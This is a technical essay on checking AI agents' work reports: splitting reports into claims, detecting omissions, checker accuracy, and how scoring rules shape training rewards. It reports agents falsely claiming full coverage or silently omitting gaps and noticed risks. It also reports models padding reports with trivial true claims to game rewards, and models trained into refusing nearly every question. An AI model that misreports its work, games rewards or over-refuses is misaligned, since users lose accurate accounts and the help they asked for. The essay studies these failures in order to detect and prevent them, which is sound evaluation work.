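Suppose an agent finishes an invented task with this report:

"I renamed the option in all eight modules, removed the old parser, ran the full test suite with no failures, and added a migration note. The migration is complete."

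The agent renamed the option in only seven modules. The other three actions happened as described, and the tests passed because none of them used the option in the eighth module. There are no plans, opinions or stated causes to deal with, so the procedure gives four units:

| Action | Act | Outcome | Extent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | The agent edited the modules | The option has its new name | Eight claimed, seven found | False |
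| Removal | The agent deleted parser code | The old parser is gone | The whole parser | True |
| Testing | The agent ran the tests | There were no failures | The full suite | True |
| Note | The agent wrote a migration note | The project has the note | One note | True |

The user asked for only these four things, so the last sentence, "The migration is complete," just repeats them, and the splitter should merge it with the rest. If the migration had also involved changing settings on the live servers, the sentence would add a claim and need its own unit.

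The same report gets very different scores depending on how the splitter counts:

| Split | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Four event units | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Four event units, with the last sentence counted separately | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| One claim for each module, with the other three actions | 10 of 11 | 91% |

Wang and colleagues judged each report as a whole when they audited agents that build other agents. One report they marked as unsupported said that a web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, a judge had told the agent that wrote the report that no citations matched. By the same standard, the migration report would also be marked as unsupported for missing one module.

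Counting the last sentence separately penalizes the agent twice for one unfinished rename. Counting each module separately shrinks the penalty, and shrinks it further as the number of modules grows. If the agent missed one of forty modules, 42 of 43 claims would be true, or 98%, while the score from four event units would still be 75%.

Event units have a weakness too, because their score doesn't show how many modules the agent missed. If the agent had renamed the option in only one of the eight modules, three of the four units would still be true. With one claim for each module, the score would drop to 4 of 11, or 36%. The user should receive the recorded count along with the score, since the count distinguishes "one of eight" from "seven of eight". The choice of unit matters even more in training, where an agent can learn to write whatever kind of sentence scores best.

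### What no split can find

Suppose the user had also asked the agent to update the deployment script, but the agent didn't do it and didn't mention it in the report. None of the four splits would then contain a claim about the script.

Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks published in September 2026. One task was to audit the security of a billing service, and another was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. They ran twelve models, generally 20 times on each task, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. A program then compared the list of files with the agent's tool results. The test was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

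In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model sorted the final reports from those 774 incomplete runs into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that coverage was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Checking claims can catch the 409 explicit overclaims. In the 213 silent omissions, the agent made no claim of full coverage to check, so every statement in its report could be true.

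Ignoring omissions would distort comparisons between models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 36 of 61. Grok looks far more honest if only these explicit claims are counted, but it failed to disclose incomplete coverage in another 54 reviews, while Opus 5 had no such omissions. Counting both false claims and omissions, Grok's reports were misleading in 76% of its incomplete reviews and Opus 5's in 59%.

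Omissions also left users with less reliable reviews. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that didn't mention a gap missed 42.0% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably lead to overclaiming. Five tasks are also too few to represent everything agents do.

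One way to look for omissions is to compare the report with everything in the trajectory. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this and found that reports referred to about one in eleven of an agent's actions. Sessions averaged about 65 tool calls, though, and most users don't want to hear about every file the agent opened. This comparison can identify what a report leaves out, but not which of those things it should have included.

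In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a user needs. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failures, progress and risks. A model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports and 92.7% with the full records. The gap was similar, 36.1 points, on a sample of questions that two other models judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, so trivial questions don't explain it.

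Many of the omissions were details missing from true claims. Two annotators examined a sample of facts that the reports had failed to convey. One attributed 55.4% of the gap to facts that the report mentioned without enough detail and 42.1% to facts that it didn't mention at all. The other's figures were 59.2% and 33.7%. In one Django task, for example, a report mentioned a test with a fake version of psql, a database tool, but didn't explain that the agent had written two test scripts or what each one did. Splitting the sentence about the test more finely wouldn't have added the missing information.

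### Taking the required items from the task

Smyth and colleagues could detect silent omissions because their list of files came from the task. To check a work report for omissions, a checker needs a similar list of what the user asked for, made independently of the agent's report. Many requests don't include such a list, so someone has to split the request as well as the report.

VeriCUA offers a set of rules for this. Sun and colleagues instruct a model to turn a user's request into requirements as follows:

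- Each requirement contains one checkable fact, so a compound request becomes several requirements.
- "All" and "each" mean every member of the set.
- Counts are exact. "Take one video" means exactly one new video.
- Requirements describe the final state, not the steps that lead to it.
- The model adds nothing that the request doesn't imply. If the user didn't name a folder, no particular folder is required.

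The rule about exact counts mattered in one run where the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three, then claimed to have finished. A model that judged the final screenshot and an automatically generated checking program both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

VeriCUA also inspects the app before it writes the requirements. If the task is to save a note, VeriCUA may find the folder where the app keeps notes. The checker can then look in that folder, but the folder doesn't become a requirement. A similar inspection might have helped in case r7420, where the agent updated one form and overlooked separate controls on the same page. The checker can use the agent's message that it has finished to guide the search for evidence, but not as proof that a requirement has been met.

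On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, VeriCUA wrongly passed 7.7% of the failed runs, compared with 15.4% for the screenshot judge and 16.9% for the generated program. This comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the splitting rules contributed. VeriCUA also gave no verdict on 18% of the runs, which the researchers counted as failures. In another analysis, it recognized fewer successful runs as the number of hard requirements rose. Each added requirement is another chance to reject good work, so requirements need a stopping rule, as claims do.

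The rule about final states needs an exception for work reports. Reading a file usually doesn't change it, so a list of final states would leave out "read every file", which is what OverclaimBench measures. If the user asks for a particular process, such as reading every file or running the full test suite, the list should include it. The splitter shouldn't invent steps that the user didn't ask for.

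With the deployment script added to the request, the migration task has five requirements: the renamed option, the removed parser, the full test run, the migration note and the updated script. The checker compares these with the report's four units and finds none for the script. It can then look at the script to see whether the agent updated it. If so, the omission did little harm, but if not, the user needs to know. The checker should state separately that three of the four reported actions were true and that one of the five required items was unreported.

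A list of requirements still can't cover problems that the user didn't foresee. In another of the Django tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the agent noticed that changing a password could cause a server error for some custom user models instead of logging the user out, but it never mentioned this in its progress reports. A splitter working from the report and the request would miss that risk. A checker would have to search the trajectory for problems that the agent had noticed, then see whether the report disclosed them.

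## Fitting claim size to the checker and the evidence

A split that suits the reader can still lead to checking errors. Some checkers make more mistakes on long claims and others on short ones, and any checker can go wrong if it gets the wrong part of the log. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the size of claims in agents' reports. The available evidence comes from biographies, general-knowledge answers, medical advice and rumours, so it applies to agents' reports only as far as the checking problem is similar.

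### Checkers that work best at different sizes

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. The researchers started with single facts that people had picked out of generated biographies. They joined these in pairs, then joined the pairs, and so on until a claim held sixteen facts. They also cut single facts into nearly empty pieces and gave these an atomicity of −1. One such piece was "String exists", which came from a statement about a book of poems.

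They then measured each checker's confidence at each size:

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

A checker's confidence is the gap between P(true) and P(false), the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, so 90% on "true" and 10% on "false" gives a confidence of 0.8. When the checkers could look up evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for Llama 3 8B, two for an older Llama model, and four for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned to check facts. FActScore's rule, which aims for one fact per claim, suits only Llama 3 8B of these three.

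Lu and colleagues built DyDecomp, a small model that decides whether to split each claim again. Magomere and colleagues later found that it splits very little. When it does split a claim, a larger language model cuts the claim in two and the checker judges both halves. The training reward is the checker's average confidence on the halves minus its confidence on the original claim. If confidence was 0.5 on the whole claim and is 0.8 and 0.6 on the halves, the reward is 0.2.

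With Llama 3 8B as the checker and starting claims of two or four facts, DyDecomp raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over existing splitting methods. On biographies written by Perplexity AI, a search tool, accuracy also rose, by an average of 0.12. On ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose but Lu and colleagues report almost no gain in accuracy, and their figures for four-fact claims show a loss. When the checker could look up evidence for those claims, DyDecomp scored 0.652, while the existing methods scored between 0.809 and 0.887.

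A checker can be confident and wrong, even though confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across checkers and claim sizes. If a splitter turns "I fixed the failing tests" into "the agent fixed tests", the checker will probably become more confident, but the claim will no longer cover the test that the agent skipped.

The rule for combining verdicts may explain the results on both sets of biographies. A claim passed only if all its pieces passed, so a method that makes fewer pieces will tend to pass more claims. On the four-fact ChatGPT claims, several existing methods scored exactly 0.835, the score a checker would get by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of them were false. On the Perplexity claims of the same size, several scored exactly 0.392. DyDecomp may have gained on one set and lost on the other just by passing more claims.

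These checkers are small models from 2024 or earlier. When Magomere and colleagues retested DyDecomp in 2026, they also used small models, but on a wider range of text. They scored each method by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on supported and unsupported texts, on a scale of 0 to 100. Splitting very little and splitting very finely did about equally badly. DyDecomp averaged 1.66 claims per text and scored 65.9, while FActScore averaged 22.92 and scored 65.5. Two methods that averaged about eight claims scored 69.8 and 71.8. That average covers single sentences that needed two or three claims and long answers that needed thirty, so eight claims isn't a target for every text.

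The same researchers found that fitting a splitter closely to one checker can worsen results on some kinds of text. They trained a version whose reward depended only on correct formatting and the checker's results. On the Perplexity biographies, which resembled its training data, it made fewer claims than the untrained model (1.49 per sentence instead of 2.00), and macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On general-knowledge answers it also made fewer claims, but macro-F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9.

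Changing the checker can do more damage. When Magomere and colleagues paired their best splitter with a checker it had not been trained with, macro-F1 on the long Copilot answers fell from 59.2 to 18.7. The new checker rejected claims too readily, and each answer had about thirty claims. Anyone who replaces the checker should therefore test the splitting rule again.

### Easier checks against added noise

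Hu and colleagues explain why splitting helps in some studies and hurts in others. A small claim is easier to judge, but each additional claim needs its own search for evidence, and the splitter itself makes mistakes. In simplified form:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(parts) × (1 − E)

Suppose a single search has a 5% chance of misleading the checker, while splitting the text and running all the searches has a combined 15% chance of causing an error. A weak checker that would otherwise be 70% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on parts would go from 66.5% to 76.5% with splitting. A strong checker that would otherwise be 90% and 95% accurate would drop from 85.5% to 80.75%, because it gains less from easier claims but faces the same added risk of error.

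Their experiments fit this account fairly well. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, for text left whole and for two splitting methods:

| Text | Checker | Whole | FActScore's splits | VeriScore's splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
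| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

AlignScore, the weakest checker, gained two points from FActScore's fine splits. MiniCheck lost nearly nine on the same sentences, and GPT-4o mini lost more than seven on the longer answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and harms strong ones. But VeriScore's larger claims hurt AlignScore and helped GPT-4o mini, so the way a splitter works matters as well as the strength of the checker.

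In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split 3,000 texts, each one to nine sentences long and taken from Copilot answers, into a set number of claims. For single sentences, accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. For longer texts it rose at first and then fell, and the best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences. That would be a poor limit for work reports, because a single sentence can describe several actions. The first sentence of the migration report in the previous section describes four, and with only one claim per sentence, the checker would have to judge them all together.

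To find out what the noise consisted of, the researchers read cases where the checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of splitting error, which would look like this in a work report:

- Missing context: "The migration ran cleanly on the test database" loses "on the test database".
- Ambiguity: a claim reads "It works now", and nothing identifies "it".
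- Over-splitting: the list includes "the project has a test database".
- Changed meaning: "The plugin should start" becomes "The plugin starts".

FActScore's method mostly over-split, while VeriScore's tended to drop context, which is the more dangerous mistake in a work report.

### Newer checkers

Current models are much stronger than any of these checkers, so they should do best with fairly large claims if Hu and colleagues are right. The medical study by Iqbal and colleagues supports this, since grouping claims helped most when the answers were long and the checker was strong. Grouping also cut the number of calls to the checker by 24–73%, although the saving disappears if an expensive model does the grouping.

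In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. With one prompt, Zhang asked the model to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference, and with another, to judge the candidate whole. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four. Even without splitting, every model was right at least 93% of the time.

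On a dataset where the faulty answers were incomplete, judging the answer whole was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting it into claims. With the splitting prompt, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete, because it could find support for every claim in them. Splitting the reference and looking for each of its claims in the answer worked best. Opus 4.6 scored 97.5% with this method, 85.0% when it judged the answer whole and 77.8% when it split the answer.

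This is encouraging for the approach in the previous section, where the checker compares a report with a list of items from the user's request. But the margin would probably be smaller on real reports, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the items in the reference, and such a list exposes that kind of gap. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate did better than judging it whole.

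*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* reports the closest experiment on agents' work, covering 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on coding, business and other tasks. The method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into parts, judges each part in a separate call and multiplies the probabilities. On all three benchmarks, its estimates matched the agents' actual success rates more closely than a model's direct estimates of its confidence that the agent had succeeded.

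In that paper, a prompt that described the same splitting procedure but asked for only one overall estimate did not produce the same improvement, so the gain came from judging the claims separately and then combining the results. But the method splits the statement that the task succeeded, not what the agent wrote. Wang and colleagues judged agents' reports whole and Yang and colleagues judged them claim by claim, but neither group checked the same reports at several claim sizes while holding everything else fixed.

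### Giving each claim its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they matched evidence to claims in different ways. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours.

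With the unsplit rumour and all its evidence, the model's macro-F1 was 0.564 out of 1. The table shows its scores when it also received the claims:

| Labels on the claims | Each claim with its own evidence | All the evidence repeated after each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| No labels | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each claim had both its own evidence and a correct label. The correct labels revealed much of the answer, so 0.627 is an upper limit. The bottom row is closer to real use. With matched evidence and predicted labels, the score was slightly above the unsplit result. That gain may not be real, because the score varied between runs and came from a smaller test set. When the model received all the evidence after every claim, wrong labels lowered the score far more. On MMM-Fact, another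 fact-checking dataset, adding unlabelled claims with repeated evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

A log creates this problem whenever one command bears on several claims. Suppose that in the first invented case the agent ran a suite of 200 tests, and the output ended with 199 passed and 1 skipped. A checker that received the whole output with each claim could take "199 passed" as support for all of them. A better method is to point the checker to the part of the record that settles each claim:

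| Claim | Evidence to show the checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the full suite | The command and its options | True |
| No test failed in that run | The summary line | True |
| The twelve tests that had failed now pass | The results for those twelve tests | False, because one was skipped |
| The result applies to the finished code | The times of the run and of the last edit | True only if no edit followed the run |

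*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method with a similar structure. Software first lists each tool call in the log with its result, and claims can then cite these entries. For each condition that a claim must meet, the method records whether the log is enough to settle it or whether the checker has to examine the delivered files. For example, the log is enough to check "The agent ran the full suite", but the checker has to read the docs to check "The docs are correct".

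In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, one piece of evidence can also belong to several claims, and its label can differ from claim to claim. The test output above could support the claim that no test failed but undermine the claim that all twelve now pass.

Even with the right evidence, the checker will sometimes be unsure, and Akhter and colleagues suggest that it should then leave the claim unresolved. They compared Qwen3-14B, which labelled about 16% of the claims "unverified", with a weaker checker that did so for 35%. The weaker checker labelled claims much less accurately, but its labels were nearly as useful for judging whole rumours when each claim had its own evidence. However, it identified only 3.9% of the false claims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen3-14B. A work-report checker that cautious would be almost useless. The user should at least receive a list of the unresolved claims, so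 that nobody mistakes them for claims that passed.

### How false alarms add up

The best figures for real work reports come from Yang and colleagues' test of FaithDetector on 409 reports containing 2,356 claims, or about 5.8 claims per report. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful, compared with 78.75% for the simpler method.

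FaithDetector correctly left alone 97.76% of the faithful claims. That sounds safe, but it means that each true claim has a 2.24% chance of a false alarm, and a report with more claims has more chances. If the errors are independent, a report with n claims, all true, will draw at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.9776ⁿ

For an average report of 5.8 claims, this is 1 − 0.9776^5.8, or about 12%. If the same report were split into 30 claims, it would be 1 − 0.9776^30, or about 49%.

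Among 100 reports with the error rate that Yang and colleagues found, about 63 would contain no unfaithful claims. FaithDetector would wrongly flag about 8 of those 63 with 5.8 claims each, and about 31 with 30 claims each. It would also flag most of the 37 reports that do contain an unfaithful claim, so with 30 claims each, nearly half of the flagged reports would be false alarms. To wrongly flag only 12% of the reports without unfaithful claims at 30 claims each, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about one in 230 true claims, instead of one in 45.

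Event units don't avoid this, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of separate judgements. The migration report has four units, each with an act, an outcome and an extent. If the checker judges all twelve parts separately and a unit fails when any part fails, an entirely true report of that size has a 24% chance of a false alarm. Judging the parts of a unit together in one call might make the checker's errors less independent, but nobody has measured this.

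The calculation also assumes that the checker's errors are independent and that the 2.24% rate holds for claims of any size. The errors are probably not independent, since a checker that misreads one test run may get three claims wrong at once. Fewer reports would then contain a false alarm, and the true figures would be lower than 12% and 49%. The 2.24% rate comes from claims of one size. Smaller claims might be easier to judge, or harder because they lose context.

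Case n120, the false alarm described in the first section, shows how finer claims could raise the false-alarm rate. FaithDetector rejected the claim that `npm install` had generated package-lock.json, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. A finer split could add claims that the file was in the right folder and that it listed the right packages, and a checker this strict would require separate confirmation for each. Whoever sets up the checker should decide beforehand whether a command's success counts as evidence that it had its normal effect.

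How much a false alarm matters depends on how the verdicts are combined. If one failed claim flags the whole report, finer splitting makes a true report more likely to be flagged. If the score is the share of claims that pass, a wholly true report averages 97.76% however many claims it is split into, and one false alarm lowers the score by 20 points with five claims but only about 3 points with thirty. A claim that is actually false lowers the score by the same amount when it is caught, so finer splitting also makes real falsehoods affect the score less.

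### Testing a splitting rule before use

The published results conflict, and none settles how finely to split work reports, so anyone who adopts a splitting rule should test it with the checker and logs they will use. The tests below take fairly little effort.

One way to test a split is to plant a single false detail in a report that people have checked and found true. For example, "I renamed the option in seven of the eight modules" could be changed to "all eight", with the log left unchanged. The claim about the renaming should now fail, and every other claim should keep its verdict. If the report still passes, the split may have dropped the number, or the checker may have missed the error. Reading the list of claims will show which. If claims about other actions fail too, the split has spread one error across several claims.

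The planted errors should resemble those that coding agents make, such as overstated coverage, a result from the wrong version, or a test that used a stand-in for the real program. The original report should go through the same process, because a rule that rejects everything would catch every planted error but be useless. Even with 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 86% could easily be ten points too high or too low, so a few examples won't be enough. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, since an agent that has misunderstood its own work will often write a consistent but wrong account.

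Another test is to split the same report twice and compare the scores. In the migration example, counting the last sentence separately lowered the report's score by 15 points, though the work and the wording hadn't changed. If repeated splits regularly differ by that much, the scores can't show that one agent is five points more honest than another. Running the checker twice on one fixed list of claims also helps, because some of the variation may come from the checker. The comparison should also include the unsplit report, since several of the checkers that Hu and colleagues tested did better without splitting.

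Correcting the bad splits by hand and scoring the reports again also helps show how much the splits matter. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) did this in *VETSCORE* for a system that checks answers to veterinary questions against the sources they cite. They inspected the splits of 120 passages, most of them about a sentence long, and found faults in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unexplained reference, and one had claims with no useful information. Correcting these splits changed the scores of the 11 passages by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change across all 120 passages was only 0.006.

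Kartáč and colleagues could reasonably conclude that their splitter was good enough, but other splitters may not be. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and repair the faults in FActScore's splits of ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. With VeriScore's splits, it rose by only one point. Even when the average change is small, a single case can be serious, so the people running the test should look at the largest changes individually, especially where a correction turns a pass into a failure.

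Splits that closely match ones made by people don't always lead to better checking. Iqbal and colleagues tried two ways of having a model group medical claims. One matched the human groupings more closely (0.756 against 0.734), but checkers found false claims better with the other. A splitting rule still has to be tested with the checker, even if it looks right to a careful reader.

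## How the number of claims changes a per-claim reward

A per-claim reward depends on how many true and false claims a report contains, so changing the splitting rule changes the reward. The table shows the size of this change for the invented report "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs", where the only false part concerns the skipped twelfth test. The score is the share of claims that are true.

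| Split | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| One claim for each clause | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Act and outcome apart for the tests | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Act and outcome apart for the tests and the docs | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The 2-of-3 split, plus "the project has tests", "the project has docs" and "some tests were failing" | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| One claim for each test and one for the docs | 12 of 13 | 92% |

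Every row has exactly one false claim, so the score rises only because the total does.

The number of claims can vary this much unintentionally, because it depends on which model extracts them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model, compares several extraction models. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters extracted an average of 8.5 claims per answer, while one of the same size trained to imitate GPT-5 extracted 46.7. One false claim would lower the percentage of true claims in an answer by about 12 points with the first model and 2 with the second.

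### Three simple rewards

Let T be the number of true claims in a report and F the number of false ones. Three simple rewards are:

share = T ÷ (T + F)

points = T − F

all-or-nothing = 1 if F = 0, otherwise 0

Suppose the splitter separates act and outcome for the tests, so that two of the three claims are true. The agent then adds seven filler claims that are true but useless to the user, such as "the project has a test folder" and "I opened the docs page".

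| Reward | 2 of 3 true | 9 of 10 true |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Points | 1 | 8 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, makes answers more likely if they score above the average of several written for the same prompt. Suppose four reports make the same false claim about the tests, and one of them also has the seven filler claims. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the padded report gets 0.90 and the others 0.67, for an average of 0.725. Training then reinforces the padded report, though it is no more honest than the others. With the all-or-nothing reward, all four score 0, so padding gives no advantage, but the model also learns nothing from that group.

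The three rewards also differ in when an agent gains by adding a claim it is unsure of. Let p be the probability that the claim is true.

If the reward is the share of claims that are true, adding a claim raises the score on average when the claim's probability of being true, p, is higher than the current share. An agent whose report is 67% true gains on average by adding a claim that is 70% likely to be true. An agent whose report is entirely true can't raise its score, and lowers it on average by adding a claim that is 95% likely to be true. Filler that is certain to be true raises the score only if the report contains a false claim. Rewarding the share therefore encourages careful agents to leave claims out and careless ones to keep adding them.

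If a report gains one point for each true claim and loses one for each false claim, adding a claim raises the expected score when its probability of being true, p, is above one half. A larger penalty raises that threshold. If each false claim loses 9 points, p has to be above 90%. But filler is almost certain to be true, so nine filler claims still cancel one lie. This reward therefore encourages long reports made of small, safe statements.

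Points work better for short answers, which leave little room for padding. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a reward that only separates right from wrong answers with one that also gives a middle value for declining to answer. The simpler reward did well on accuracy, but the three-valued one produced the most truthful models, with competitive accuracy.

The reward for declining has to be chosen carefully, though, because a model may learn to decline too often. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever p is below two thirds. In four of their training runs, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of the questions. In a fifth, which began with supervised training and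 used a lower learning rate, it refused about 0.2%. In a work report, the equivalent of a refusal would be "I worked on the tests, but some may still fail."

With the all-or-nothing reward, each added claim multiplies the chance of success by p, so any uncertain claim lowers it. A claim that is certain to be true leaves the chance unchanged, whether it is useful or filler. The agent therefore gains nothing by adding information, and the safest report is short and vague. A perfect checker would return the same result however finely the report was split, as long as the splitter kept the false part. A real checker sometimes flags true claims as false, so a finer split makes even an honest agent more likely to lose the reward.

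### What all-or-nothing rewards do in training

Two studies trained models with an all-or-nothing reward and got quite different results.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Coverage, a measure of how much of the needed information an answer contains, fell from 0.459 to 0.334. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average fell from 19.4 claims to 8.6, and coverage fell by more than half. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers had to penalize answers too short to judge.

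Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found much less harm from an all-or-nothing reward. Their checker compared each answer with web pages, without splitting it into claims, and gave a reward of 0 only if it found a contradiction. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. A per-claim reward lowered the share only to 51.7%. It also cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers argue that a model can't exploit a reward that gives no partial credit by changing its style.

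The different rules for false claims may explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Yang and colleagues also penalized claims that lacked support, which gives a model more reason to leave out anything uncertain. Chen, Asai and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and stopped training if its score on any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%.

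Their more lenient rule would be dangerous for work reports, because an agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them could get full marks if nothing in the trajectory contradicts the claim.

### How *Core* exposed padding

*Core*, the 2024 method for filtering claims, came with the first clear demonstration that padding works. The researchers wrote a few biographies by hand that contained only obvious facts, and others that repeated one easy fact in different words. They had a model write more in each style, then trained language models to answer ordinary biography requests in the same styles.

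Mistral 7B, a small language model, scored 54.0% on factual precision when it wrote normal biographies. The version trained on obvious facts scored 83.0%, and the repetitive version scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after training on obvious facts. In another test, the researchers inserted errors into good biographies and then appended trivial sentences. With enough trivial sentences, the damaged biographies outscored the originals.

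*Core* chooses which claims to count before the checker gives its verdicts. Each claim has a weight, and the method selects the allowed set with the greatest total weight. No selected claim may imply another, which removes paraphrases. At least a chosen proportion of the selected claims must also follow from the text they came from, which limits the splitter's mistakes.

If every claim has the same weight, the method selects as many claims as it can, so it favours the finest split. It may also replace an informative claim with a less informative one. For example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969", so the method can keep only one of them, and it could keep either.

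*Core* therefore weights each claim by how surprising it is:

weight(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of statements that are almost certainly true of any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". P(c | H) is a language model's estimate of the claim's probability given that list. A claim that is certain has a weight of 0, and less likely claims have larger weights.

This weight also determines when a coarse claim should stay whole. Suppose claim c₁ splits into c₂ and c₃. *Core* keeps c₁ if its weight is greater than the other two combined, which happens when

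P(c₁ | H) < P(c₂ | H) × P(c₃ | H)

*Core* keeps the coarse claim when its parts are less likely to be true together than if they were independent. The paper's example is "the coin lands heads and tails". Each part has a 50% probability, but they can't both be true. Scoring the parts separately gives 50%, whereas *Core* keeps the claim whole and gives it 0.

The same rule could preserve the false claim "the migration ran cleanly on the production database". Suppose a migration has a 60% chance of running cleanly and a 50% chance of running on production, but only a 20% chance of both. Since 20% is less than 60% × 50% = 30%, the rule in *Core* would keep the claim whole. If the chance of both were 40%, the rule would select the two parts instead, and the error could disappear again. The rule uses these probabilities to decide whether to split the claim, regardless of what the user needs to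 know.

With *Core*, the scores of biographies full of obvious facts dropped to 36.2% for Mistral and 0.68% for GPT-2. Ordinary biographies lost only about four points, but ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so the filter can also lower the scores of unpadded text.

In the 5-of-6 split of the invented report, *Core* could remove the three background claims if H contained the facts in the user's request, and the score would return to 67%. It would be less effective against claims that are surprising but useless, such as "the test log has 4,182 lines". *Core* also tests the method only as a way to score text. An agent trained against it would have many chances to find such claims.

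### Filler in training rewards

Chen and colleagues designed their reward to prevent padding as well as very short answers. For an answer in the required format, it is

reward = T ÷ (N + 1) + λ log(1 + T) + μR

N is the total number of claims, and T is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is close to the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. R measures relevance and is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

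They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
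| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to the precision reward raised precision by almost five points, even though the answers contained slightly more unsupported claims, because the model also added about eight supported claims per answer. Many of these were general statements with little bearing on the question. The judge rated these answers lowest, although they had the highest precision in the table.

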